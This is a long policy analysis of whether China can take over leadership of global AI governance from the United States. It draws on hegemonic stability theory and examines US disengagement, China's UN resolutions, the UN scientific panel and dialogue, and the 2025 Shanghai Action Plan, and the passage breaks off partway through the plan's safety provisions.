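# Whether China can take over leadership of global AI governance from the United States

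## What it takes to lead AI governance, and what the United States gave up

Global AI governance is the set of rules, standards, institutions and shared practices that states use to deal with artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. It includes United Nations resolutions, treaties, technical standards, export rules, joint safety tests, and the training and equipment that richer states give to poorer ones. No single body runs it. Until 2024 the United States probably did more than any other government to shape it. Since 2023 China has proposed its own rules and institutions, including the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body with headquarters in Shanghai. In 2025 and early 2026 the American government abandoned much of the work it had led. Whether China can replace the United States depends on what leadership requires, which scholars of trade and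 money have debated since the 1970s.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the program on data. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from them, such as help with biological or cyber attacks or loss of human control over a system. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Vaknin (2026), in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, notes that open weights can lessen a user's dependence on the supplier. However, the developer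 cannot recall an open-weight model, no matter who is using it or for what.

### Why an order might need a leader

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that the most reliable supplier of international order is one dominant state that is able and willing to pay for it. The American economist Charles Kindleberger made the case in 1973 in *The World in Depression*, his history of the Great Depression. He argued that Britain had kept the world economy steady before 1914. After the First World War, Britain no longer had the means, and the United States had the means but did not see the job as its own. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his summary: "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." The job was expensive because the leader had to keep its market open to goods that found no buyers elsewhere, lend long-term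 when trade turned down, and supply short-term credit in a panic.

The stability that came of this was a public good, a benefit that others can enjoy without paying for it or using it up. Cohen's history of the theory, *A Really Big Question* (2008), connects this part of the argument with the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book dealt with the difficulty groups have in acting together for a common benefit. Much of AI safety is also a public good. If one government pays to develop a method for testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, and publishes it, every other government can use it for free. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, and the world ends up with less testing than people want.

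Suppose such a programme costs 10 units a year and helps twenty-one states, one large and twenty small. The large state gains 12 and each small one gains 1, for a total of 32. No small state will spend 10 to gain 1, but the large one will spend 10 to gain 12 even if the rest pay nothing, so the programme exists. Olson called a group with a member like that a privileged group, and Kindleberger's leader is such a member on a world scale. If instead two middling states gain 6 each and nobody gains more, neither will pay the whole 10 alone. They may still pay 5 each if each makes its share conditional on the other's and can see whether the other has paid. The economist Thomas Schelling called a small group of this kind a k-group.

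The theory fails in its strict form because a small group of states could supply the public good together. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argued that states with strong enough shared interests can build institutions without a dominant power, and can maintain existing ones even in conditions where they could not have created them. The argument about maintenance is less helpful for AI, where most institutions are new or still only planned. Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) went further, with formal models in which a dominant state's decline can leave the group better off and the gains better shared. The example suggests that this could happen because a second state that contributed nothing while the giant did may have to start contributing once the giant stops. The game theory in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (1997) likewise allows several leaders to supply a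 public good together.

The historical evidence for the strict form of the theory is also weak. Cohen recounts that the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who divided trade from 1820 to the 1970s into six periods, could explain only three of them with it, and that Barry Eichengreen compared three monetary episodes and found evidence for and against it. A single leader seems neither necessary nor sufficient. The theory still usefully describes what a leader has to do and the two most obvious ways to fail, lacking the means and lacking the will.

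Krasner and another political scientist, Robert Gilpin, took over Kindleberger's argument but dropped his idea that the leader is benevolent. In their version, the dominant state keeps order because it benefits from order, and it may threaten other states to make them contribute. Gilpin added that a rising power will try to rewrite the rules as long as it expects to gain more than it loses by trying. This version fits large parts of AI better than Kindleberger's does. Snidal pointed out that the theory assumes public goods. A published test method is a public good, but chips and training places are not, because the giver can grant them to one country and refuse them to another. A state that supplies chips therefore gains leverage over its customer, as well as any gratitude.

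### Four tests of a leader

Kindleberger, quoted by Cohen, described leadership as being ready to set standards of conduct for other countries, get them to follow, and take on "an undue share of the burdens of the system". That definition and his account of 1929 give three tests of leadership, and later work adds a fourth.

In 1929, Britain lacked material capacity and the United States lacked willingness to bear costs. In AI, material capacity means the computing power, models, money and expertise a leader can put behind its rules. Willingness to bear costs means contributing more than one's share and accepting limits on oneself, and it fades over time. In his 2012 essay *Hegemony and After*, Keohane warned that the leader's burden tends to grow because other states shirk, and that voters in a democracy lose interest in paying when they see no immediate threat. He thought institutions were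 the best remedy because they share the burden among states.

A state follows a leader when it changes its policy because the leader asks. Signatures and praise are poor evidence of this, because states also give them to proposals that match what they already wanted. In 1984, Keohane distinguished harmony, where each state's own policy already suits the others, from cooperation, where states adjust their policies to one another. A government that already wanted cheap AI with few conditions is not following China when it votes for a Chinese proposal that calls for it.

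Credibility is whether others believe the leader will keep its promises and not exploit their dependence. Kindleberger gave it little attention. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000), a study of how the winners of great wars rebuilt international order, covers it more fully. Ikenberry argued that weaker states fear a strong state will dominate or abandon them. A leader that wants lasting support has to calm both fears by joining institutions that limit its own freedom of action. He thought democracies were better at this than other states because institutions between democracies are harder to undo, which would put China at a disadvantage.

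| Test | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| Material capacity | The state's share of world compute; how many of its models are at the frontier; how much money and how many experts it can send abroad |
| Willingness to bear costs | Whether it pays its assessed contributions (the dues an international body sets for each member) in full and on time; whether it gives more than that; whether it accepts limits on its own companies and agencies |
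| Followers | Whether other states change laws or purchasing rules at its request; whether they ratify its treaties or only sign them; whether their support survives pressure from a rival power |
| Credibility | Whether it keeps promises after they become costly; whether it can lose a vote in the bodies it founds; whether it goes on supplying partners during a quarrel |

These tests can conflict. The more compute and the better models a state controls, the more other states need it and the more they have to fear from it. Ikenberry also saw this imbalance as an opportunity for a bargain, because a very strong state has the most restraint to offer and weak states have the most reason to accept. Some tests are also harder to assess than others. A state's share of world compute can be expressed as a number, though the figure is disputed, while deciding whether a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta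 rewrote a rule because Beijing asked takes judgement and sometimes guesswork.

### Three outcomes under one word

People who ask whether China will "lead" may mean quite different things. Full succession would mean that China passes all four tests across the whole field, and that other governments turn to Beijing as they once turned to Washington. The obvious precedent, the shift from Britain to the United States, took two world wars. Keohane observed in 1984 that dominant powers have usually arisen only after major wars, and Ikenberry's study examines the aftermath of such wars, when the winner has suddenly gained power and the old order has been destroyed. Nothing like this has happened in AI, so full succession is a very demanding standard.

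It is easier for a state to lead on some issues than on all of them. A state might lead on capacity-building but have little influence on frontier risk, or the reverse. Capacity-building means training, equipment and advice that help other states use and govern AI themselves.

Leadership could also be joint or absent. Under joint leadership, the United States and China, perhaps with the European Union, would act as the small group that pays in the example above. Under absent leadership, no state takes on the burden. Writing in 1973 about the United States and Europe, Kindleberger described three ways leadership could be absent. The two might compete for the lead, one might be unable to lead and the other unwilling, or each might veto proposals and make none of its own. He also described three hopeful outcomes, which were a revival of American leadership, a European takeover, and international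 institutions with real authority. He found the last the most attractive and perhaps the least likely. In the early 2010s, Eichengreen and DeLong were tempted to add China as a possible leader, but noted that Beijing had so far been reluctant.

For frontier risk, joint leadership by the United States and China may matter more than which country leads. A safety rule that binds only one country's developers does not prevent the other country's models from causing the same harm, which could cross borders.

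### What Washington dropped

American leadership in AI governance grew out of earlier internet diplomacy. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes how American diplomats had promoted an internet where information flowed openly and companies and civil groups had a share in governance. This approach spread democratic values and suited American firms. American AI diplomacy was similar. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a US-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. That November in San Francisco, the United States convened a new international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier AI.

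The tone changed at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to The Spectator's transcript. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not.

Experienced staff are harder to replace than a speech is to reverse. On 11 July 2025 the State Department fired between nine and eleven people from its three-year-old Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy and began dividing the bureau among other parts of the department, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The department also fired all five civil servants in the office that coordinated its diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, although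 some Foreign Service officers stayed on. A spokesperson said many of the offices due to close had outlived their purpose or duplicated others. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, replied that foreign governments had valued having one place to go. Although the department was breaking up the cyber bureau, it told lawmakers that the bureau would absorb the AI office's work, according to FedScoop.

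In a 2025 statement at the United Nations, the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance over AI". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council that concern about existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 did give diplomats one task in international bodies, which was to counter Chinese influence.

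On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the UN climate convention and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. None of the 66 is devoted to AI. The closest are the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which works on cyber capacity-building. The list does not include two bodies that matter more for AI: the International Telecommunication Union, where states negotiate technical standards, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that agreed principles on AI in 2019. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) says the practical effect is hard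 to measure because Washington was already disengaging from some of the 66 bodies. In AI, the order probably damaged American credibility more than it damaged any particular piece of work.

Funding cuts are a firmer sign that the United States is pulling back from the United Nations. The UN bills the United States for 22 per cent of its regular budget and a slightly larger share of its peacekeeping budget, according to the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank. The Trump administration's first package of spending cancellations cut $1 billion from three UN-related accounts.

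### What it kept

The American government gave up very little material capacity. Vaknin describes a strategy of controlling advanced chips, the equipment to make them, computing infrastructure and the leading models. Export controls on chips, which began under President Joe Biden, protect that position. So does Pax Silica, an initiative through which Washington works with allies on semiconductors, computing and supply chains. According to Vaknin, Chinese open-weight models come close to the leading American ones on some tasks and cost less to use.

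Washington also still wanted other countries to follow it, but on different terms. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, meaning everything from the chips up. Kratsios offered to help partner countries build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. This is Gilpin's kind of leader rather than Kindleberger's. A country that runs its public services on American chips and models has to accept American terms, whether or not it has signed anything. *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (Keohane, 2016) sums up hegemony as "the ability to make and enforce the rules". By early 2026 the United States had lost interest in making common rules for AI, but its chips still gave it one of the best means of enforcing them.

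It is fairly clear that the United States now, as in 1929, has the means to lead but not the will. It is less clear whether China is like Britain in 1929, which was willing to lead but lacked the means, or like the United States in 1945, which had both.

Scholars have misjudged American power before. Cohen recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s he and most of his colleagues took American decline for granted. The country's share of world output had fallen from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter in 1975, and in 1984 Keohane thought its leadership was unlikely to revive before the end of the century. The British scholar Susan Strange objected that the United States still dominated the structures that mattered, including new technology. Its share of output levelled off, and Keohane later conceded that he should have listened to her. This time the United States has mainly lost the will to lead,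 which can return quickly. A new president could rejoin many of the 66 bodies and hire diplomats within a single term, but it might take much longer to persuade other governments that his or her successor would stay in them.

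## China at the United Nations: the capacity-building resolution, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

China's bid began in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a declaration of principles called the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's foreign infrastructure programme. Within a week, China's Permanent Mission to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General with its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has no deadlines, budget or voting rules, but Chinese diplomats have used two of its ideas ever since.

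One idea in the Initiative is national sovereignty over AI. Under it, suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs, and every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its political system. The other idea is that AI should be something like a public good, looked after by the United Nations. China called for shared knowledge, open-source technology, help for developing countries and UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. The Initiative does not use the term "public good", which fits only the shared knowledge and open-source technology.

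Both ideas suit China. A rule against "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" would count against American chip export controls, then a year old. The Initiative also proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them always under human control. Hardly any of this safety content reappeared in the resolution that China took to the General Assembly the following summer.

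### Two resolutions in 2024

A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to states. It can set up UN bodies and commission reports, but it cannot require a government to regulate a company or pay for a training centre. The United States sponsored the first one on AI, and its representative said it had worked with more than 120 other countries on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The General Assembly adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a little over three months after the US one.

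| | American-sponsored resolution 78/265 | Chinese-sponsored resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Co-sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140 |
| Scope | Civilian AI only | Civilian AI only |
| Main subject | Safe and trustworthy AI, with help for developing countries | Help for developing countries |
| Testing and incidents | Testing before deployment; reports of faults and misuse from users and outsiders | Mentions testing only as a stage in a system's life |
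| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Rights "must be respected" |

The Chinese resolution has fifteen numbered paragraphs. In eleven of them the Assembly "encourages" or "calls upon" others to take steps such as training people, increasing financing or transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", which means that the technology's owner may refuse. Only one paragraph sets a task with a deadline. It asks the Secretary-General to report, without extra funding, on the difficulties developing countries face. The resolution asks developed countries in particular, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to do more capacity-building. China counts itself as a developing country, so the wording lets Beijing decide how much of this work it should do.

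The American and Chinese resolutions are similar in some respects despite the two countries' rivalry. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the United States drafted, promises in its first numbered paragraph to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". China's resolution opens with the same promise in the same words. It also repeats most of the American definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the reference to human rights, but omits "privacy preserving".

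China's own two ideas, national sovereignty and a central role for the UN in AI governance, did less well in the drafting. Basu describes the resolution as connecting AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty, but the word "sovereignty" does not appear in it. The closest phrase refers to each country's "needs, policies and priorities". China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that he wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. In the adopted text, the Assembly supports a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation", which is much narrower and was hardly in dispute.

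The resolution's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI immediately gave China a phrase it could quote against the United States. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that, on the day of adoption, Fu criticised a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said that American actions did not foster such an environment. The United States had supported the resolution, but it lost little by accepting the clause, which was not binding.

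The American resolution was more useful than the Chinese one for addressing frontier risk. It lists seventeen measures for governments to promote, including risk management throughout a system's life and human oversight of automated decisions. Fu called the resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and his own as about capacity-building. That was a fair description, and the division of labour was sensible as long as both governments wanted to do their part.

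### What a co-sponsor gives

The General Assembly adopted the capacity-building resolution without a vote, after about 140 countries had co-sponsored the draft. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) treats the number of sponsors as proof of leadership and inaccurately describes the adoption as "over 140 countries saying yes".

The sponsor counts are weak evidence of allegiance. The United Nations has 193 members, so if 123 sponsored the American resolution and more than 140 sponsored the Chinese one, at least 70 sponsored both. China itself sponsored the American resolution. Zambia was among the 55 countries that put forward the American draft in March 2024, and by December it was co-chairing a new group with China.

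A government can co-sponsor a resolution of this kind without spending money, changing a law or damaging its relations with another country. In July 2024, co-sponsors did not even risk annoying the United States. Sponsorship shows that a government likes the subject and is willing to appear beside China. It also shows that Chinese diplomats can do the slow work of building a text that nobody blocks (Xinhua mentions four rounds of consultations), which is a skill a leader needs. But it would be better evidence that governments follow China if a ministry rewrote its AI budget or purchasing rules after the resolution, or if a government sponsored a Chinese text against American pressure.

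### The Group of Friends

China and Zambia chair the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building. In UN usage, a "group of friends" is an informal circle of states that meets to discuss and promote a subject. It cannot make decisions for other members.

Secondary accounts are unclear about when the Group of Friends began. Basu writes that it tabled the 2024 resolution, which cannot be right because the resolution dates from 1 July 2024 and the group first met on 3 December. *China strives to facilitate global sharing of benefits from AI development* (He, 2024), an article for the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, calls that meeting the group's "official establishment". The note to UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* describes it as a follow-up to the resolution. The order matters because a bloc of eighty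 states that had drafted a resolution together would be a much stronger sign of organised support for China than a discussion group that China set up five months later.

The figure of eighty is also weak evidence of support for China, because it only counts attendance at a meeting. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reports that representatives of more than 80 other countries attended the group's first meeting, including France, the United Kingdom and China's main rival, the United States. *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025), from the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), reports that more than 70 countries sent people to the group's event in New York the following May. The group's known output is meetings, events and seminars. These may help a small delegation find out what training is available, but the group itself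 does not provide the training.

### A panel and a dialogue that China did not design

The United Nations now has two standing bodies on AI, neither of which originated with China. An expert group advising the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in September 2024, and governments accepted both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. According to CSIS, Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on the details. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

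The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they publish one report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond.

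The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of at most two days, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the scientific panel's report and a list of other subjects. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary, and there is no negotiated declaration. Neither body covers military AI. Both rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue them during a review in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

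China took part in these negotiations mainly through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Speaking for the bloc on the day of adoption, Iraq said its "considerable flexibility" should not be taken for a retreat on capacity-building or on developing countries' share in decisions. The European Union welcomed the outcome and stressed the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. According to CSIS, many Western states wanted experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries wanted governments to have more control over the choice. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General would run an open call and propose 40 names, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the General Assembly would appoint them.

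China's side got capacity-building and open-source AI onto the Dialogue's list of subjects. But the list also includes human rights and leaves out sovereignty, which Iraq named as one of the bloc's principles. Basu thinks Beijing increasingly believes it can control the United Nations. If so, this negotiation should have made Beijing doubt that.

### The vote on the Panel and the meeting in Geneva

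The Assembly usually makes appointments like these without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine's delegate explained that he objected to the Russian expert on the list. Newsday reports that China voted in favour, along with Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia.

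Most of the evidence suggests that the United States brought this defeat on itself rather than being beaten by China. The members of the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea all supported the list, and they had their own reasons for wanting an independent panel rather than following Beijing. The vote damaged American credibility because the United States had asked the Assembly to help govern AI in March 2024, then told it to leave the subject alone less than two years later. China has kept to roughly the same position since 2023. Other governments will have noticed the difference, although China has not yet had to give anything up at the United Nations to maintain that position.

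After the vote, China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The Panel's first report, published shortly before the Dialogue met, covered a wider range of issues. According to UN Geneva's *AI Governance*, the Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", on its own or in the hands of malicious users. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, adds that the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because these would have politicised the evidence.

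The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States attended despite its vote in February. In June, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) had reported a State Department official's view that some coordination could be worthwhile. Washington kept its presence modest. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

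In the session on AI divides, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the United Nations the "main channel" for governance and asked for a focus on capacity-building, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He also defined "digital sovereignty" as a country's right to choose its AI products without anyone forcing it to take sides. This was a change of emphasis from 2023, when sovereignty had mostly meant that foreign suppliers should obey local law and keep out of local politics. For a government under American pressure not to buy from China, the new emphasis is a much more practical promise, and it also protects Chinese sales. Jia then invited everyone to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi opened in person eleven days later.

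The preparations for Geneva produced the best available evidence on whether China leads opinion at the United Nations or shares it. Over six months the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis is therefore popular with the governments that vote in the General Assembly. But developing countries had wanted training, equipment and money for digital technology long before China made AI capacity-building its theme, and even the American resolution began with the digital divide. This looks more like what Keohane calls harmony, where governments already want the same thing, than like governments following China.

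It also hinders work on frontier risk. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Severe harm from frontier AI is not one of them, although the Panel had just warned of it. The United States supplied the paragraphs on testing and safeguards in 2024 but has since stopped pressing for them at the United Nations. China has used its speeches there to ask for something else. The European Union still argues for a scientific baseline and against a race to the bottom, but it has few frontier developers to restrain.

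### Is China shaping the rules or choosing weak ones?

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China is using international bodies to spread its domestic rules. Under one Chinese standard, a developer must sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than five per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that covers politically inconvenient material. If other countries copied such rules, Chinese models would already comply, while American companies would have to build a separate model for each market, censor their models' answers or stay out.

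The argument is coherent, but the General Assembly's texts give it little support. If China were writing its domestic rules into them, one would expect some trace of data screening, content control or respect for political systems, but neither resolution 78/311 nor resolution 79/325 contains any. Wong and Fedasiuk think the language on algorithmic bias in Beijing's proposals echoes Chinese regulation, but the American resolution has very similar language. They also acknowledge that Chinese engagement may have been "more performative than substantive", though they think it would improve China's reputation anyway.

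Their better evidence comes from outside the UN. They cite an official Chinese count of 505 proposals in 2025 to the two main international bodies for industrial standards, many of them related to AI and the internet, though they note a debate about whether China is putting quantity first. They consider the sale of Chinese infrastructure, with advice and rules attached, the most important route for Chinese influence. A standard that engineers build into a product, or a data centre that a ministry cannot easily replace, probably does more to spread Chinese practice than any text the UN adopts.

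The opposite reading is that China supports UN forums because they are too weak to bind anyone, including China. There is little doubt that they are weak. Magliveras, a professor of international law, wrote in August 2026 that the UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation of AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. It is harder to show that China wanted them to be weak. Any text that 193 governments accept without a vote is likely to be mild, and the United States, which also sponsored a non-binding resolution, now opposes even these bodies. China did at least call in 2023 for discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

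Still, China's requests fit this reading better than the first. The Initiative proposed decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies" among countries. Consensus lets any state block a rule it dislikes, and a state with frontier developers has the most reason to do so. In their statements on resolution 79/325 and on the Panel, China and its bloc pressed for capacity-building and a larger voice for developing countries, neither of which would restrict a Chinese company. China later founded its own institution, WAICO, outside the UN system, although the treaty lists convergence with the UN process among WAICO's functions.

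China has gained a good position at the United Nations while giving up very little. It helps to set the agenda and is on the popular side of most arguments, but it has accepted no limits on itself. Judged by willingness to take on burdens, this is not yet leadership. China could change this without waiting for Washington by helping to fund the Panel and the Dialogue, which depend on voluntary contributions that donors must make public.

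The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be more revealing than the first. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. If China proposes common testing or incident reporting that would apply to its own developers, it will be much harder to argue that it prefers weak forums. If it again asks only for capacity-building, most governments will probably agree, as they did before.

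## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

The World AI Conference in Shanghai adopted the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. Chinese ministries run this yearly event with the city government, so China had more freedom over the text than it has at the United Nations, where it can blame mild wording on the need to satisfy 193 governments. This made the plan an easy place for China to make firm commitments to other countries, or ask for some in return, if it wanted to.

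### From industry fair to diplomatic stage

The World AI Conference began in 2018 as part of China's industrial policy. The central government had published its first AI strategy the year before, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Shanghai's leaders wanted much of that work to happen in their city. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how a city plan for 2019 to 2021 used the conference to gather "global innovation resources". Xi Jinping wrote to the first conference that AI raised new questions about law, security and jobs, which countries should explore together. But the prominent participants in the early years included businessmen such as Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who debated Elon Musk there in 2019.

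Diplomacy became central to the conference in 2024. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, gave the opening speech and was the first person of his rank to attend. Ministers from other countries met alongside the exhibition, and the conference issued a Shanghai Declaration on developing AI and keeping it safe. In 2025 the opening ceremony drew more than 1,000 senior representatives from over 40 countries and international organisations, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The trade fair also kept growing. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports more than 800 companies and 3,000 products. In July 2026 Xi attended in person for the first time, as Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026) reports, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres,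 gave an opening address.

Fewer well-known Americans attended as the diplomats arrived. Musk, Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had spoken at earlier conferences, but Thome found none of them at the 2026 conference. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* does list Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, among the speakers at a safety forum that week.

In his 2025 speech, Li mentioned hallucinations (false statements AI models present as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, and called for agreement on how to balance development with security. He described global governance as fragmented and said China was willing to offer more solutions. His main announcement was a proposal for a new international body, which became WAICO. The conference formally adopted the Action Plan, though commentators often credit Li with unveiling it. Concordia AI's *Special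 Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, points out that the central government did not issue the plan directly and that nobody had publicly named a government body to carry it out.

### What the thirteen points require

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes AI in its opening lines as "an international public good that benefits humanity". The newsletter Sinocism translates the Chinese more cautiously, saying that AI "can also serve as" one. The cautious version describes AI more accurately, since much of what the plan covers, such as data centres, is not a public good.

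| Subject | Who should act | Closest thing to a duty | Money, deadline or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading the use of AI (points 1, 2, 3 and 9) | Governments, companies, researchers and citizens, with public bodies in the lead | Public bodies should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use | None |
| Infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy (points 4 to 7) | An undefined "we" | Helping developing countries to get and use AI | None |
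| Standards and safety (points 8 and 10) | "We", standards bodies and industry | "Timely" risk assessment | None |
| The UN, capacity-building and dialogue (points 11 to 13) | "We", "leading countries in AI", companies and think tanks | Fulfilling what states agreed in the Global Digital Compact | None |

None of the thirteen points commits a named party to do something specific that others can verify. All thirteen are exhortations. The phrase "we need to" occurs 26 times, and the word "China" never occurs. Point 9 comes closest to a rule because it concerns a task that public bodies, which governments control, could perform. But the plan does not specify who would assess these bodies' AI systems, how often, or whether anyone outside would see the results. The only year in the thirteen points is 2030, which refers to the UN's existing development goals.

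Some of the plan's ideas would be ambitious if anyone adopted them. Point 4 mentions a unified standard for computing power, point 6 a global platform for sharing data, and point 7 joint standards for the energy and water that AI uses. Point 12 comes closest to identifying who should pay, because it encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure, set up joint laboratories and train people in developing countries. China and the United States are both leading countries in AI, but the plan does not specify how they should split the cost.

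The Action Plan is weaker than the General Assembly resolution on capacity-building that China sponsored in 2024, although China needed far fewer governments to agree to the plan. An international appeal is bound to be softer than a law, but the resolution at least asked the Secretary-General to write a report by a certain date. Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, says that China and "global partners" initiated the plan jointly, so other governments may have softened it, but the plan names no partners. Even if they did, China could have added its own pledge without anyone's permission.

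In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a collection of expert comments, Graham Brookie argues that China ultimately wants to replace an order in which companies and civil groups share in governance with one built on state control. The plan's text supports this only in part. Point 13 proposes a "multi-stakeholder governance model" that includes companies, think tanks and researchers, but point 11 favours a "multilateral" system that respects national sovereignty, and in UN debates "multilateral" usually means that governments decide. In the same collection, Iria Puyosa notes that point 6 calls for data to flow in an "orderly" way as well as freely. She says that in Chinese data policy, language about keeping data flows secure often signals that the state will keep control of them. Many African governments may like this, she adds, but digital rights groups in Africa and Latin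 America often fear that it will make surveillance easier.

### The safety provisions

Point 10 contains most of the plan's safety measures. Under it, countries should "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" and explore "categorized and tiered management", which means stricter rules for riskier systems. In practice, testers would give a model a set of tasks before its release, and the results would determine which rules applied to it. The effect would depend on the choice of tasks and the score that triggers the stricter rules, but the plan doesn't specify either.

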